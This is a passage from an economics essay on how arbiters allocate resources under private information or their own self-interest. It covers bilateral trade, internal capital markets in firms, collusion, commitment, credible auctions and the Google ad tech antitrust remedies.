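Private information alone causes a more limited loss. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is $1/2$ Efficient* (2026) proves that the second best preserves at least half of the first best when one buyer and one seller have independent values, and that some distributions come arbitrarily close to that limit. Earlier work had guaranteed less than a third. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to markets that match many buyers and sellers. If an arbiter's rule preserves much less than half of the first best in such a setting, private information alone cannot explain the loss.

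The worst losses from a self-interested broker require unusual distributions. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if both traders have the same distribution, and it meets a condition that excludes very heavy tails, a broker that posts the most profitable pair of fixed prices preserves at least 1/36 of the first best. A less informed broker may do less harm. If the traders' distributions are identical and the broker sees only one random draw for each trader, charging the buyer the larger value and paying the seller the smaller preserves at least 1/12 of the first best, whatever the distribution. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) studies this limited knowledge further. Together with Zhang's result, this means that the arbiter's effect on trade depends on what it learns. Knowing a component's actual value tends to make trade more efficient, but knowing only how values are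 distributed can help the broker choose a price that excludes most buyers.

### When a self-interested intermediary is better than none

The average surplus of 1/12 under a profit-seeking broker is better than none if the traders cannot deal directly. But if they can, they have little reason in the uniform example to use an uninformed broker, because direct bargaining can reach 9/64. Even when the seller just names a final price, the average surplus is 1/8, because a seller with value $c$ asks for $(1+c)/2$ and the buyer accepts whenever $v$ is at least that price.

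The comparison can change when the seller's information affects what the object is worth to the buyer. The owner of a used car, for example, may know about a fault that would lower its value to anyone. The asking price then partly signals the car's condition, and the effort to signal good condition can prevent sales. *Essays on Intermediation in Trade Problems* (Çeliktemur, 2014) analyses a profit-seeking intermediary that knows neither side's information and offers a menu of prices. The seller can still sell directly, so the intermediary has to offer at least as much as a direct sale would bring. Çeliktemur derives the exact condition under which the intermediary makes trade more efficient than any equilibrium without it.

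The benefit disappears if the seller can commit to a selling procedure before learning the car's condition, because the seller's own best procedure then already achieves the second best. This kind of intermediary therefore solves a problem that the seller could also solve by committing earlier.

In a separate model where values are independent and private, Çeliktemur finds that competition between intermediaries reduces the harm. Their profits fall to zero, and the allocation becomes the one a seller would choose to maximize its revenue. In the uniform example, this raises the surplus from 1/12 to 1/8, which is still below 9/64 because the seller keeps its market power.

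### Why mild self-interest can be invisible

Most arbiters probably care about both the components and themselves. Let $w$ be the weight that an arbiter puts on its own profit and $1-w$ the weight it puts on the total surplus. In the uniform example, a trade with gap $z$ is then worth

$$(1-w)z+w(2z-1)=(1+w)z-w$$

to the arbiter on average. It wants to arrange the trade only if this is positive, which requires a gap of at least $w/(1+w)$. A fully benevolent arbiter wants no minimum gap, while one that cares only about profit wants a minimum of 1/2.

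But any gap below 1/4 produces a deficit. An arbiter that cannot run a deficit must use a gap of 1/4 whenever it would prefer a smaller one, which is the case for every $w$ below 1/3. An arbiter with a weight of 0.3 on its own profit therefore chooses the same allocation as a benevolent one and makes the same average profit of zero. Its self-interest affects the allocation only when $w$ exceeds 1/3. At $w=1/2$, the minimum gap is 1/3 and the surplus falls from 9/64, or about 0.141, to about 0.123.

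An arbiter with no selfish aim may still require a gap larger than the second best. A government that cares only about its citizens may want revenue from a market because raising the same money through other taxes would do damage elsewhere. Loertscher and Niedermayer cite estimates that each dollar of tax revenue imposes a further social cost of 20 to 60 cents. They calculate that such a government should put a weight of 0.17 to 0.38 on revenue. At the upper end, it would require a gap of about 0.27, slightly more than the second best.

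The gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of values. If both values are uniform on [0,2], the second best requires a gap of 1/2. An observer who wrongly believes they are uniform on [0,1] would see the gap that a profit-maximizing broker would choose under that distribution.

### Caps set by a benevolent arbiter

The same ambiguity arises without money. In the brain model of Alonso and colleagues, a benevolent executive caps the resources of two cognitive systems because it does not know their needs. Harm grows with the square of the shortage, and the executive sets each cap so that one more unit would, on average, help a system at its cap as much as it would help the system performing the basic motor task.

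In the uniform example, each cognitive system's need lies between 0 and 1, and the basic system could use the entire supply by itself. If all tasks matter equally, each cognitive system is guaranteed 1/5, and its cap rises to 1/3 when the other needs nothing. The expected sum of squared shortages is about 0.40 with full information and 0.47 with these caps. A rule that always satisfied one system before the others would raise it to at least 0.64. The caps therefore reduce the damage that private information causes, even though a system that hits its cap receives less than it needs.

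A cap by itself is no evidence that the arbiter is selfish, and a low cap is only weak evidence. If an observer finds that each cognitive system is guaranteed only 1/9, an executive with its own stake in the basic task might have chosen that figure because it counts shortages in that task twice as heavily. But an executive that weighs all tasks equally would choose the same guarantee if the cognitive systems' needs never exceeded 5/9. The two executives' rules respond differently to demand. While one cognitive system is below its guarantee, each additional unit it takes lowers the other's cap by 4/5 of a unit under the first executive and by 2/3 under the second.

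### Observations that would separate the two causes

The most direct evidence comes from letting the arbiter learn one component's value. Suppose the seller's value in the trading example becomes public and the buyer's remains private. A benevolent arbiter can set the price equal to the seller's value and achieve every worthwhile trade. A profit-seeking broker who knows the seller's value is 0.2 charges 0.6, so buyers with values between 0.2 and 0.6 still don't trade. Revealing both values would test the allocation less usefully, because both arbiters would then achieve every worthwhile trade and only the payments would differ.

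Giving the arbiter a grant that it may keep could reveal mild self-interest that a ban on deficits hides. In the uniform example, a benevolent arbiter with a grant of 1/6 would spend all of it on subsidizing trade, reducing the minimum gap from 1/4 to zero. An arbiter with $w=1/5$ would spend only about 0.04, reducing the gap to 1/6, and keep the rest. An arbiter with $w$ of 1/3 or more would change nothing and keep the entire grant.

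Fees may also reveal the arbiter's aims when the components' values are hidden. Loertscher and Niedermayer show that an intermediary can implement any of these trading rules by letting the seller name a price $p$ and charging a fee that depends on it. In the uniform example, the profit-maximizing fee is $p/2$, while the second-best fee is $p/2-1/4$, which becomes a subsidy at prices below 1/2. They suggest using observed fees to judge how competitive an industry is, for instance in antitrust cases against auction houses. The method requires estimates of how supply and demand respond to price and assumes that the intermediary chose its fees optimally.

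Where there are no payments, repeated allocations can at least show whether private information is present. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, a system that needed a lot in one period receives a higher cap in the next, because the executive infers that its task is probably difficult. With full information, past needs would have no effect. Alonso and colleagues connect this prediction to brain-imaging evidence that activity persists in a system after its task becomes less demanding. Such persistence would be evidence that private information helps cause the caps, but it would not rule out favouritism, because an executive with a favourite task would learn from past needs in the same way. To detect favouritism, an observer would need to know how much each system needed and compare the shortages it suffered with the importance of its task to the whole.

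## Capital budgets inside firms as a test of the two explanations

Firms are a good place to test whether private information or the arbiter's own aims cause misallocation, because they record what each division asked for, what it received and how it later performed. An internal capital market is the system by which headquarters distributes a firm's cash among its divisions. The divisions know more about their projects than headquarters does, and the chief executive may want things that the shareholders do not. Most research on internal capital markets measures surplus by the value of the whole firm, so a benevolent headquarters is one that tries to maximize that value.

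### What each explanation predicts

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains common budgeting practices as a response to information that divisions have and headquarters lacks. A manager who likes running a large operation will overstate what the division needs. In models of this type, headquarters responds with a ceiling on spending, which it may raise after an audit. The firm can then invest too little where capital is most productive and too much where it is least productive.

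Suppose, for example, that a division's best investment is 10 in a good year and 4 in a bad one, the two are equally likely, and only the manager knows which kind of year it is. If audits are too expensive, headquarters has to set one budget for both. If the loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget and the best investment, the best single budget is 7, which leaves the division 3 short in good years and lets it overspend by 3 in bad ones.

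*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) considers a manager who comes across new projects over time. Under certain conditions, headquarters does best to give the manager a spending account that grows over time. The manager can use this account to pay for any project below a certain size, while headquarters keeps authority over larger ones.

The simplest explanation based on self-interest is that the chief executive enjoys running a large firm. This could explain why a firm invests too much overall, but not why the money goes to the wrong divisions. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, point out that a chief executive who wants a big empire will presumably also want a valuable one, and so will spend any given budget on the best projects. Pet projects are an exception, but Scharfstein and Stein find it implausible that chief executives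 systematically prefer weak divisions.

Their own model has self-interest at two levels. Each division manager divides a fixed amount of time between productive work and improving his prospects elsewhere, for example by speaking at industry events. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting the work, so he has more reason to do this. To keep him, the chief executive must satisfy

$$w_i+\gamma\,\theta_i\,k(I_i)\ \ge\ g(r_i)$$

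Here $w_i$ is his wage, $I_i$ is the capital his division receives, and $\theta_i k(I_i)$ is what the division produces with it. He enjoys a small fraction $\gamma$ of that output as a private benefit, such as prestige. He spends time $r_i$ on his prospects, which gives him the outside option $g(r_i)$. The chief executive can meet this participation constraint with either wages or capital. Shareholders would prefer wages but cannot enforce that choice.

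Suppose a firm has two divisions, software and hardware, and the manager of hardware, the weaker one, needs another \$100,000 to stay. He enjoys 5 cents of private benefit for each dollar his division produces, so moving enough capital from software to raise hardware's output by \$2 million would keep him. If software's output then falls by \$5 million, the firm loses \$3 million. A chief executive who enjoys 2 cents of every dollar the firm produces loses only \$60,000. She will prefer this to a cash payment if the \$100,000 would come out of money she could otherwise use herself. If she also owned 5 percent of the firm's output, moving the capital would cost her \$210,000, and she would pay cash.

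Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales explained a similar pattern in 2000 without assuming that headquarters is self-interested. In their model, as Scharfstein and Stein describe it, headquarters gives the weaker division extra capital so that the division will cooperate better in joint production. The distortion comes from power among the divisions, and even a headquarters that cared only about the firm's value would accept it.

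| Explanation | Expected distortion | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Too little capital for productive divisions, too much for unproductive ones | Where headquarters knows least |
| Empire-building chief executive | Too much investment overall | Where the chief executive bears little of the cost |
| Chief executive who pays managers in capital | Strong divisions subsidize weak ones | Where divisions differ greatly and the chief executive has weak incentives |
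| Power among divisions | Strong divisions subsidize weak ones | Where divisions differ greatly |

All of these explanations except simple empire-building can lead firms to give weak divisions too much capital and strong ones too little, so evidence of this pattern does not identify the cause. Seeing which firms have the largest distortions is more informative.

### Divisions compared with stand-alone firms

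To judge whether a division receives the right amount of capital, researchers usually measure its prospects with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the value of its assets. A division has no market value of its own, so they use the typical Q of stand-alone firms in the same industry. If capital goes where prospects are best, investment should rise with Q.

Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, studied 165 firms that were diversified conglomerates in 1979. Divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than their stand-alone peers, and those in low-Q industries tended to invest more. Scharfstein called this equalizing pattern a sort of socialism, and found it especially in the conglomerates' smaller divisions. By 1994, 55 of the firms had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one core business, and their investment had become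 more like that of stand-alone firms.

In *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010) compared conglomerates' unrelated divisions with stand-alone firms matched by industry, year, size, age and profitability. The divisions' investment again responded less to Q, mainly because divisions in high-Q industries invested too little relative to their peers. The other accounts can explain this shortfall, but simple empire-building does not.

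Both studies found a stronger effect in conglomerates whose top managers owned small stakes. This favours an explanation based on the arbiter's self-interest, since a manager's shareholding has no obvious effect on what headquarters knows. The evidence is indirect, however, because managers may tend to own smaller stakes in larger and more complicated firms, where headquarters may also know less about the divisions.

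A more basic objection is that firms choose to diversify. A firm may buy other businesses because it has few good projects in its original one, and it might have invested poorly even if it had stayed in one industry. Matching firms by age, size and profitability would not remove this difference if managers saw a decline coming before it appeared in the accounts. Earlier studies found that diversified firms sell at a discount to comparable stand-alone firms. But *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) reports that the discount disappeared or became a premium in later work that corrected for the decision to diversify. The Q of stand-alone firms may also be a poor measure of a division's prospects, which would make the division's investment look unresponsive even if headquarters allocated capital well.

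Larrain, Sertsios and Urzúa address selection by studying business groups made up of two firms in unrelated industries between 2009 and 2013, some of which split up. To isolate the effect of a split on one firm, the researchers used shocks to the other firm's industry, which could break up the group without directly changing the first firm's prospects. Firms that became independent borrowed and invested less, and those that had performed poorly were among the most affected. This fits the idea that groups subsidize weak members, but the researchers also found evidence that belonging to a group makes it easier to borrow. The support that a weak firm loses may therefore have been useful to both the firm and the group. The groups also consisted of separate firms under common control, so the result may not apply to divisions of a single company.

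### Social ties to the chief executive

Duchin and Sosyura avoid much of the selection problem by comparing divisions within the same firm. They studied 888 divisions of 224 S&P 500 firms from 2000 to 2008. They counted a division manager as tied to the chief executive if the two had attended the same university, worked together at another firm or belonged to the same nonprofit organization. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's ties, relative to those of the firm's other division managers, was associated with 8.5 percent more capital, or about \$5.3 million a year for a typical division. In a 2012 summary of the later version, they put the figure at 9.2 percent for a connected manager. Seniority and a seat on the board had no significant effect. In *The Role of Commonality between CEO and Divisional Managers*, Gaspar and Massa (2011) also found that connected managers' divisions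 received more investment, using a large sample of American firms from 1996 to 2004.

To check whether connected managers simply run divisions that already received more capital, Duchin and Sosyura looked at cases where the chief executive changed but the division manager stayed. Capital rose when the manager had more ties to the new chief executive than to the old one, and fell when the manager had fewer. They roughly estimate that allocations after a manager's appointment account for about twice as much of the extra capital as appointments to well-funded divisions do. The result held when they excluded ties formed after the manager joined the firm, although the effect fell to \$3.6 million a year.

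The extra capital could be a favour to a friend, or it could reflect better information, if the chief executive has more reason to trust a connected manager's reports. The amounts do not distinguish these explanations, because ties affected capital more both where governance was weak and where the firm was hard for outsiders to assess. Duchin and Sosyura therefore looked at how well the firms invested and what they were worth.

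Duchin and Sosyura measured weak governance by restrictions on shareholders' rights, low institutional ownership and low ownership by managers. In the quarter of firms with the weakest governance, an increase of one standard deviation in ties was associated with a 6.3 percent lower value relative to comparable stand-alone firms. They measured poor information by how few analysts followed the firm, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed and how inaccurate they were. In the quarter of firms with the poorest information, the same increase in ties was associated with a 4.1 percent higher value. Investment also responded less to Q when ties were strong and governance was weak, and more when ties were strong and information was poor. The published version of their paper reaches the same conclusions.

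These results are the most direct evidence that both causes operate, but the measure of information is weak because it reflects how well outside analysts understand the firm, and a chief executive may know her divisions well even if analysts do not. The comparison of values also relies on stand-alone firms, so part of the selection problem returns. Duchin and Sosyura argue that this would bias their result only if the errors in the comparison were related to the managers' ties.

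### Cash windfalls in one conglomerate

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses the internal accounts of a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees to compare the planned and actual investment of its 20 business units from 2002 to 2006. The units negotiated their budgets with senior management for most of the year and then spent less than planned 83 percent of the time. This suggests that unit managers routinely overstated their needs, as the informational account predicts.

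The conglomerate's rules also resembled Malenko's solution. Units could make small investments on their own, but larger ones needed the executive board's approval even if they were already in the budget. The survey of chief financial officers in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, published in 2025, suggests such controls are common. Top managers know that divisions have their own interests and information, and use layers of approval, budgets, reporting requirements and pay schemes to limit opportunism. But a self-interested headquarters would also want these controls, because inflated requests interfere with its own plans. The survey covers top management's view of the divisions and provides little evidence about top management's motives.

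Glaser and colleagues measured the power of the 43 unit managers with six indices, which covered their careers at the firm, their similarity to the chief executive and their networking. Power had no detectable effect on planned budgets, which depended on growth prospects and profitability, but it mattered when unexpected money arrived. Headquarters sold stakes in other companies eight times, in six different quarters, and received an average of €938 million in each of those quarters. The units had not included this money in their budgets.

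An average windfall raised a unit's investment by about 41 percent. When power is measured by the career index, the increase was 2 percent for a manager at the 25th percentile and 39 percent for one at the 75th. Better information is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have helped powerful managers during the budget negotiations. The effect also remained after Glaser and colleagues controlled for two rough indicators of ability, a degree from an elite university and directorships at other companies. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse and were less productive.

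The study is less clear about why headquarters let this happen. In interviews, managers said that approval became easier after a windfall, and some thought the firm wanted to avoid accumulating cash that might attract activist shareholders. That motive would reflect headquarters' own interests. But the firm had the same chief executive throughout, so the data cannot show whether a chief executive with different incentives would have resisted the powerful managers. The evidence also comes from a single firm, and three of the six indices depend on a survey that only 20 of the 43 managers answered.

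### How much each cause explains

These data are not enough to divide the total distortion between private information and self-interest. That would require estimates of the firm's value at the first best and at the second best, but the studies measure only its value under the budgets headquarters actually set. Duchin and Sosyura's figures of 6.3 and 4.1 percent measure the effect of stronger ties in two overlapping groups of firms, not shares of a total. The 4.1 percent is also a gain from better information, not the loss that remains without it.

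Fitting a model to data might eventually separate the causes. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* combines lobbying by divisions with the cost of raising money outside the firm. But the lobbying is a division-level friction, so fitting this model would not by itself isolate the chief executive's aims.

The evidence gives a rough idea of how much connections can shift capital. Glaser and colleagues' estimates imply that a unit whose manager was at the 75th percentile of the career index would have invested about 11 percent more over the five years than one whose manager was at the 25th, if the two had invested equally apart from the windfalls. This is close to the 8.5 to 9.2 percent that Duchin and Sosyura report, although the comparisons differ. Some of that capital may have gone to good projects, so these figures do not measure lost surplus. They also omit distortions that affect connected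 and unconnected divisions alike, such as a budget of 7 for a division that needs 10.

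## What limits the arbiter: exit, collusion and broken promises

In the models of Myerson and of Myerson and Satterthwaite, a composite with a self-interested arbiter maximizes the arbiter's goal by construction, within the participation and incentive constraints. This assumes that nobody can change the outside options, that the components act separately, and that the arbiter keeps its word after learning what the components want. Without these assumptions, the arbiter may get more, or much less, than the models predict.

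### Outside options that the arbiter can change

A participation constraint guarantees a component only its outside option, so an arbiter gains by making that option worse. In the earlier example, the software division gains 10 from the engineers and could make 3 with outside contractors, so headquarters can charge it at most 7. If headquarters bans contractors, and enforcing the ban costs 1, it can charge 10 and earn 9. The engineers do the same work, and the firm as a whole is poorer by 1. Yet the surplus, which measures gains relative to having no agreement, rises from 7 to 9 because the division would now do worse without one.

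The allocation also changes when the arbiter does not know the component's value. Suppose the value is uniform on [0,1] and the outside option is worth 0.2. The arbiter's best price is then 0.4, the component accepts if its value is at least 0.6, and the arbiter earns 0.16 on average. Destroying the outside option raises the best price to 0.5 and the arbiter's average revenue to 0.25. The two parties' combined average payoff falls from 0.44 to 0.375, even though the resource sits idle half the time instead of three-fifths, because the component has lost the alternative it used whenever it refused the arbiter's price.

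Rival arbiters have the opposite effect. If another supplier offers an equivalent resource for 0.1, the arbiter cannot charge more than that. In Çeliktemur's model, such competition drives the intermediaries' profits to zero. Components can also improve their outside options, as Scharfstein and Stein's division managers do when they neglect their work to speak at industry events.

Outside options often depend on what a component privately knows. A software division with an excellent product, for example, would also gain more from hiring contractors than one with a weaker product. When the division valued the engineers at 10 with probability 0.7 and at 6 otherwise, headquarters charged 10 and left them idle three times in ten. If the high-value division has an outside option worth 5 and the low-value division has none, headquarters can charge the high-value division no more than 5, and the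 low-value division will accept that price too. Headquarters earns 5 instead of 7, but the engineers are never idle. Serving the low-value division no longer reduces revenue, because headquarters has to leave the high-value division 5 anyway.

Bruno Jullien analysed the general problem in 2000. When outside options vary with type, the virtual value becomes

$$v-\frac{\Gamma(v)-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

Here $\Gamma(v)$ is the share of the participation constraints' total weight that falls on types at or below $v$. A constraint has more weight when the arbiter would gain more from relaxing it. If only the lowest type's constraint matters, $\Gamma$ equals 1 for every type and the formula is Myerson's. If only the highest type's constraint matters, $\Gamma$ is 0 below the top and virtual value exceeds true value. An arbiter with a divisible resource then gives strong components more than the first-best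 amount to keep weaker ones, which value the extra less, from imitating them. An arbiter's self-interest can therefore cause overuse of a resource as well as idleness.

### Side deals among the components

Incentive compatibility ensures that no component can gain by lying alone, but two may still gain by lying together. In the data-centre example of Clarke and Groves's method, each division pays the centre's cost of 90 minus the total value the others report, so each can lower the others' bills by exaggerating. If the divisions with values of 50 and 30 agree to add 5 each to their reports, the three bills fall from 40, 20 and 10 to 35, 15 and 0, and a benevolent arbiter has to cover another 20 of the cost.

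Bidders for a single good gain by hiding their interest instead. With two uniform components, Myerson's auction has a reserve price of 1/2 and earns 5/12, or about 0.417, on average. If only the component with the higher value bids and shares the saving with the other, the good never sells for more than 1/2 and average revenue falls to 0.375. The arbiter could raise the reserve to about 0.577. This would increase revenue slightly, to 0.385, but the good would go unsold a third of the time instead of a quarter.

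The arbiter does better by charging the pair a flat 1/24, plus 1/2 whenever one of them takes the good. Their joint bill then no longer depends on the lower report, so they cannot reduce it by hiding the competition between them, and the arbiter again earns 5/12 on average. To keep each component honest and willing to take part, the arbiter divides the bill so that every report costs the same on average as in Myerson's auction. This sometimes requires passing money from one component to the other.

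Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1997 that an arbiter may be able to prevent collusion at no cost, and Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim extended the result in 2006. The flat fee works if the components have independent values, are risk neutral, are able to pay, and commit to taking part before they can make a side deal. If they could make the deal first, one component might bribe the other to stay away.

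Collusion does more damage when the arbiter relies on correlation between the components' values. In Myerson's example with values of 10 or 100, the arbiter earns 70 on average by attaching a bet to every low report. If both components agree to report 10 whatever their values, the arbiter sells the good for 10, pays each of them 15 and loses 20. In 2000, Laffont and Martimort studied a shared project whose beneficiaries have correlated values. They found that an arbiter who must protect the scheme against collusion can't reach the first-best allocation, which it could otherwise have reached.

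### The temptation to cut the price

A reserve price works only if the arbiter does not lower it after a refusal, because a component that expects a lower price later has a reason to refuse the first one.

Consider one component with a value uniform on [0,1] and an arbiter that can offer the good in two periods. Both parties multiply gains in the second period by a discount factor of 0.8. If the component accepts the first price whenever its value is at least $k$, a refusal tells the arbiter that the value lies between 0 and $k$, and its best second price is $k/2$. A component with a value of exactly $k$ must be indifferent between buying and waiting, so the first price $p$ satisfies

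$$k-p=0.8\left(k-\frac{k}{2}\right)$$

This gives $p=0.6k$. The arbiter's expected profit is

$$0.6k(1-k)+0.8\cdot\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{2}=0.6k-0.4k^2$$

which is largest when $k=0.75$. The arbiter therefore charges 0.45 and then 0.375, and earns 0.225. If it could commit to a price of 0.5 in both periods, it would earn 0.25. Merely announcing 0.5 would not help, because a component with a value of 0.8 would expect a second price of about 0.42 and wait for it. The component benefits from the arbiter's weakness: its average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.1625, and the surplus rises from 0.375 to 0.3875.

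The arbiter does worse still if it can go on cutting the price indefinitely. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the opening price for a discount factor $\delta$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta}}{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

and the arbiter's profit is half that. With $\delta=0.8$, the opening price is about 0.31 and the profit about 0.155. If offers follow one another so quickly that $\delta$ is 0.99, they fall to about 0.09 and 0.045. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose all its market power if it could change the price fast enough. The opening price would fall to the lowest value any buyer might have, or to the seller's cost if that is higher, and the sale would take place almost at once.

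Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved versions of the conjecture in 1986. In the standard setting, each buyer wants the good only once and has a fixed value for it, while the seller has a constant cost and no limit on how fast it can sell. If the lowest possible value is no higher than the seller's cost, as in the uniform example, the result also requires buyers to respond only to the current price, not to past offers. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that without this restriction, a seller can keep nearly the full monopoly profit, because a sudden price cut would destroy its reputation for holding firm.

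Many composites allocate resources that expire, such as an engineer's week or a person's evening. This partly protects the arbiter, because a component that waits loses the week, though what the arbiter learns may still affect the next week's price. When the resource lasts, an arbiter that always does what is best for itself at that moment can end up with less than one that can commit to future choices in advance.

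### Benevolent arbiters and commitment

An arbiter that wants nothing for itself may need commitment just as much as a self-interested one. In the trading example with uniform values, the second-best rule refuses any trade worth less than 1/4, because the risk of refusal keeps the traders honest. If the seller honestly reports 0.5 and the buyer 0.6, the arbiter has to block a trade it knows is worth 0.1. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies an intermediary that cares only about total surplus and cannot commit to such refusals.

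In their model, each trader sends one message. The intermediary then makes a binding decision on whether they trade and at what price, choosing the outcome with the largest expected surplus given what it has learned. It can therefore refuse a good trade only if it does not know the trade is good, so it asks for imprecise reports. For example, it could ask each trader only whether their value is above or below 1/2. If both answer "above", each value is 3/4 on average, so the intermediary expects no gain from trade and can refuse. It can also refuse if both answer "below", since the averages are again equal.

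With these two messages, the traders exchange the object only when the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it, just as they would at a fixed price of 1/2. The average surplus is 1/8, compared with 9/64 for a benevolent arbiter that can commit. Eilat and Pauzner prove that when values are uniform, their intermediary cannot do better than a fixed price. With other distributions it may do better, but its surplus is always strictly below the second best. An outside subsidy reduces the harm, and more rounds of messages might also help.

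The benevolent executive in Alonso and colleagues' brain model can escape this problem. If it lets each system draw resources up to a cap, it learns when a system reaches the cap but not how much more that system needs. Given that information, the cap is already the best allocation, so the executive has no reason to raise it. If the system could prove how much it needed, the executive would want to give it more, and systems with smaller needs might then have a reason to exaggerate.

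### Cheating that no component can detect

An arbiter can also break its rules while appearing to follow them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding honestly. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.6, the winner should pay 0.6. But the auctioneer can claim that someone else bid 0.89 and charge that instead. The winner cannot detect the lie, because an honest auctioneer would also charge 0.89 if the second-highest bid really were 0.89.

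Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation of this kind. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from any safe deviation. In their model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, and bidders otherwise learn only whether they won and what they must pay. They cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Similarly, an intermediary that only relays a seller's price to a buyer, for a 10 percent commission, can quote a higher price and keep the difference.

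An invented bid of 0.89 earns the auctioneer an extra 0.29 only if the bidders do not expect it. Bidders who expect to pay their full bids will bid less, as in a first-price auction, where the winner openly pays its own bid. With two components whose values are uniformly distributed and a reserve price of 1/2, a component with a value of 0.9 would then bid about 0.59. Average revenue would still be 5/12, so the auctioneer would not profit in the long run from inventing bids. But bidding its true value would no longer be a component's best strategy, and each component would have to estimate what the other was likely to bid.

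Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes revenue can have any two of the properties below, but not all three. Their theorem assumes that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution and that only the winner pays.

| Auction | Single round of sealed bids | Honest bidding always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
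| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because other bids do not affect what the winner pays. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, is credible because the auctioneer never learns the winner's value. When the bidder with a value of 0.6 drops out, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding. But it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 0.6 and 1. Pushing the price to 0.7 would succeed three times in four and earn 0.525 on average, less than the 0.6 already on offer.

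The revenue-maximizing rule sometimes requires favouring a weaker component, and the ascending auction can do this credibly too. In the earlier example, where A's value is uniform on [0,1] and B's on [0,2], the auctioneer would keep B's price 0.5 above A's as both rise. A could then win the good even when B valued it more.

Credibility is harder to achieve when the arbiter has a private use for the good, as headquarters might have its own plans for the engineers. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show that even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is then no longer credible. In their example, two bidders each value the good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost of giving it up is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with no cost should set a reserve price of 1. But if the first bidder offers 5/3, the seller can tell the second bidder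 that the reserve is 2, as it would be if the cost were 0.7. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the first offer, so the seller's average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.83. Bidders who anticipate this will bid less. Banchio and colleagues find that an ascending auction remains credible, and that announcing the reserve price publicly makes the first-price auction credible again.

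Cryptography offers another solution when the components and the arbiter are computer programs. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) describes an auction by Ferreira and Weinberg that achieves credibility and honest bidding in two rounds. Bidders first submit locked bids that they cannot later alter, then reveal them. The auctioneer must choose any fake bid before seeing the real ones, so it cannot wait for a bid of 0.9 and then invent one of 0.89. The method assumes that the auctioneer lacks the computing power to break the locks. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work extended the method to arbiters that serve several components at once under simple constraints, such as serving any three of ten, but showed that it is not credible under more complicated ones.

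### Google's advertising auctions

Google's advertising business is a real case of an arbiter that could change both the auction and the participants' outside options. Websites use Google's ad server, DFP, to decide which advertisement fills each space. Google also owns AdX, an exchange that competes to fill the same spaces and charges websites a 20 percent fee. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for both products and had unlawfully tied them together. According to PPC Land's *doj loses adx divestiture bid as brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026), her opinion condemned five practices, including these four:

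- Dynamic Allocation gave AdX a chance to buy a space before other exchanges could compete for it.
- Last Look let AdX see the best competing offer before making its own.
- Sell-Side Dynamic Revenue Share varied Google's fee from one auction to the next, so that AdX could lower it where that would win a sale.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped websites from setting different minimum prices for different buyers.

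Last Look gave Google much the same advantage as an auctioneer who sets the price after reading the bids. If a rival exchange offered \$5 for an ad space and AdX would otherwise have bid \$6, AdX could win by bidding just over \$5, and the website would lose almost a dollar. Tying weakened websites' outside options, since a website that left DFP risked losing access to the buyers on AdX. Because the case concerned monopoly, the judge did not need to decide whether Google had broken its announced rules, which is the kind of cheating that Akbarpour and Li study.

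The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, arguing that the company could not be trusted to run it. Brinkema rejected the sale in September 2026, along with a proposal to publish the code for DFP's final auction. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that she concluded access to AdX's real-time bids through other ad servers would restore competition. That access would improve the outside options of websites that now depend on DFP.

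Other remedies make cheating easier to detect. Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google's vertically integrated ad stack?* reports that Google must explain how DFP selects each winning ad, including the competing prices and any adjustments to bids, and must give websites data on both winning and losing bids in AdX. In a separate case about Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ordered the company in September 2025 to disclose material changes to its search-ad auctions. But PPC Land reports that the European Commission judged rules of conduct insufficient that same month, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while preserving their effects.

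Google had already dropped some of the practices on its own. It removed the Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, and AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* notes that AdX no longer has a first or last look. The proposed judgments, which both sides filed in October 2026, would bar Google from reviving these practices and let a monitor inspect its systems and source code for six years. But each side wanted to nominate the candidates for monitor, and Google said it would appeal.

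## Whether the composite reveals a coherent utility function

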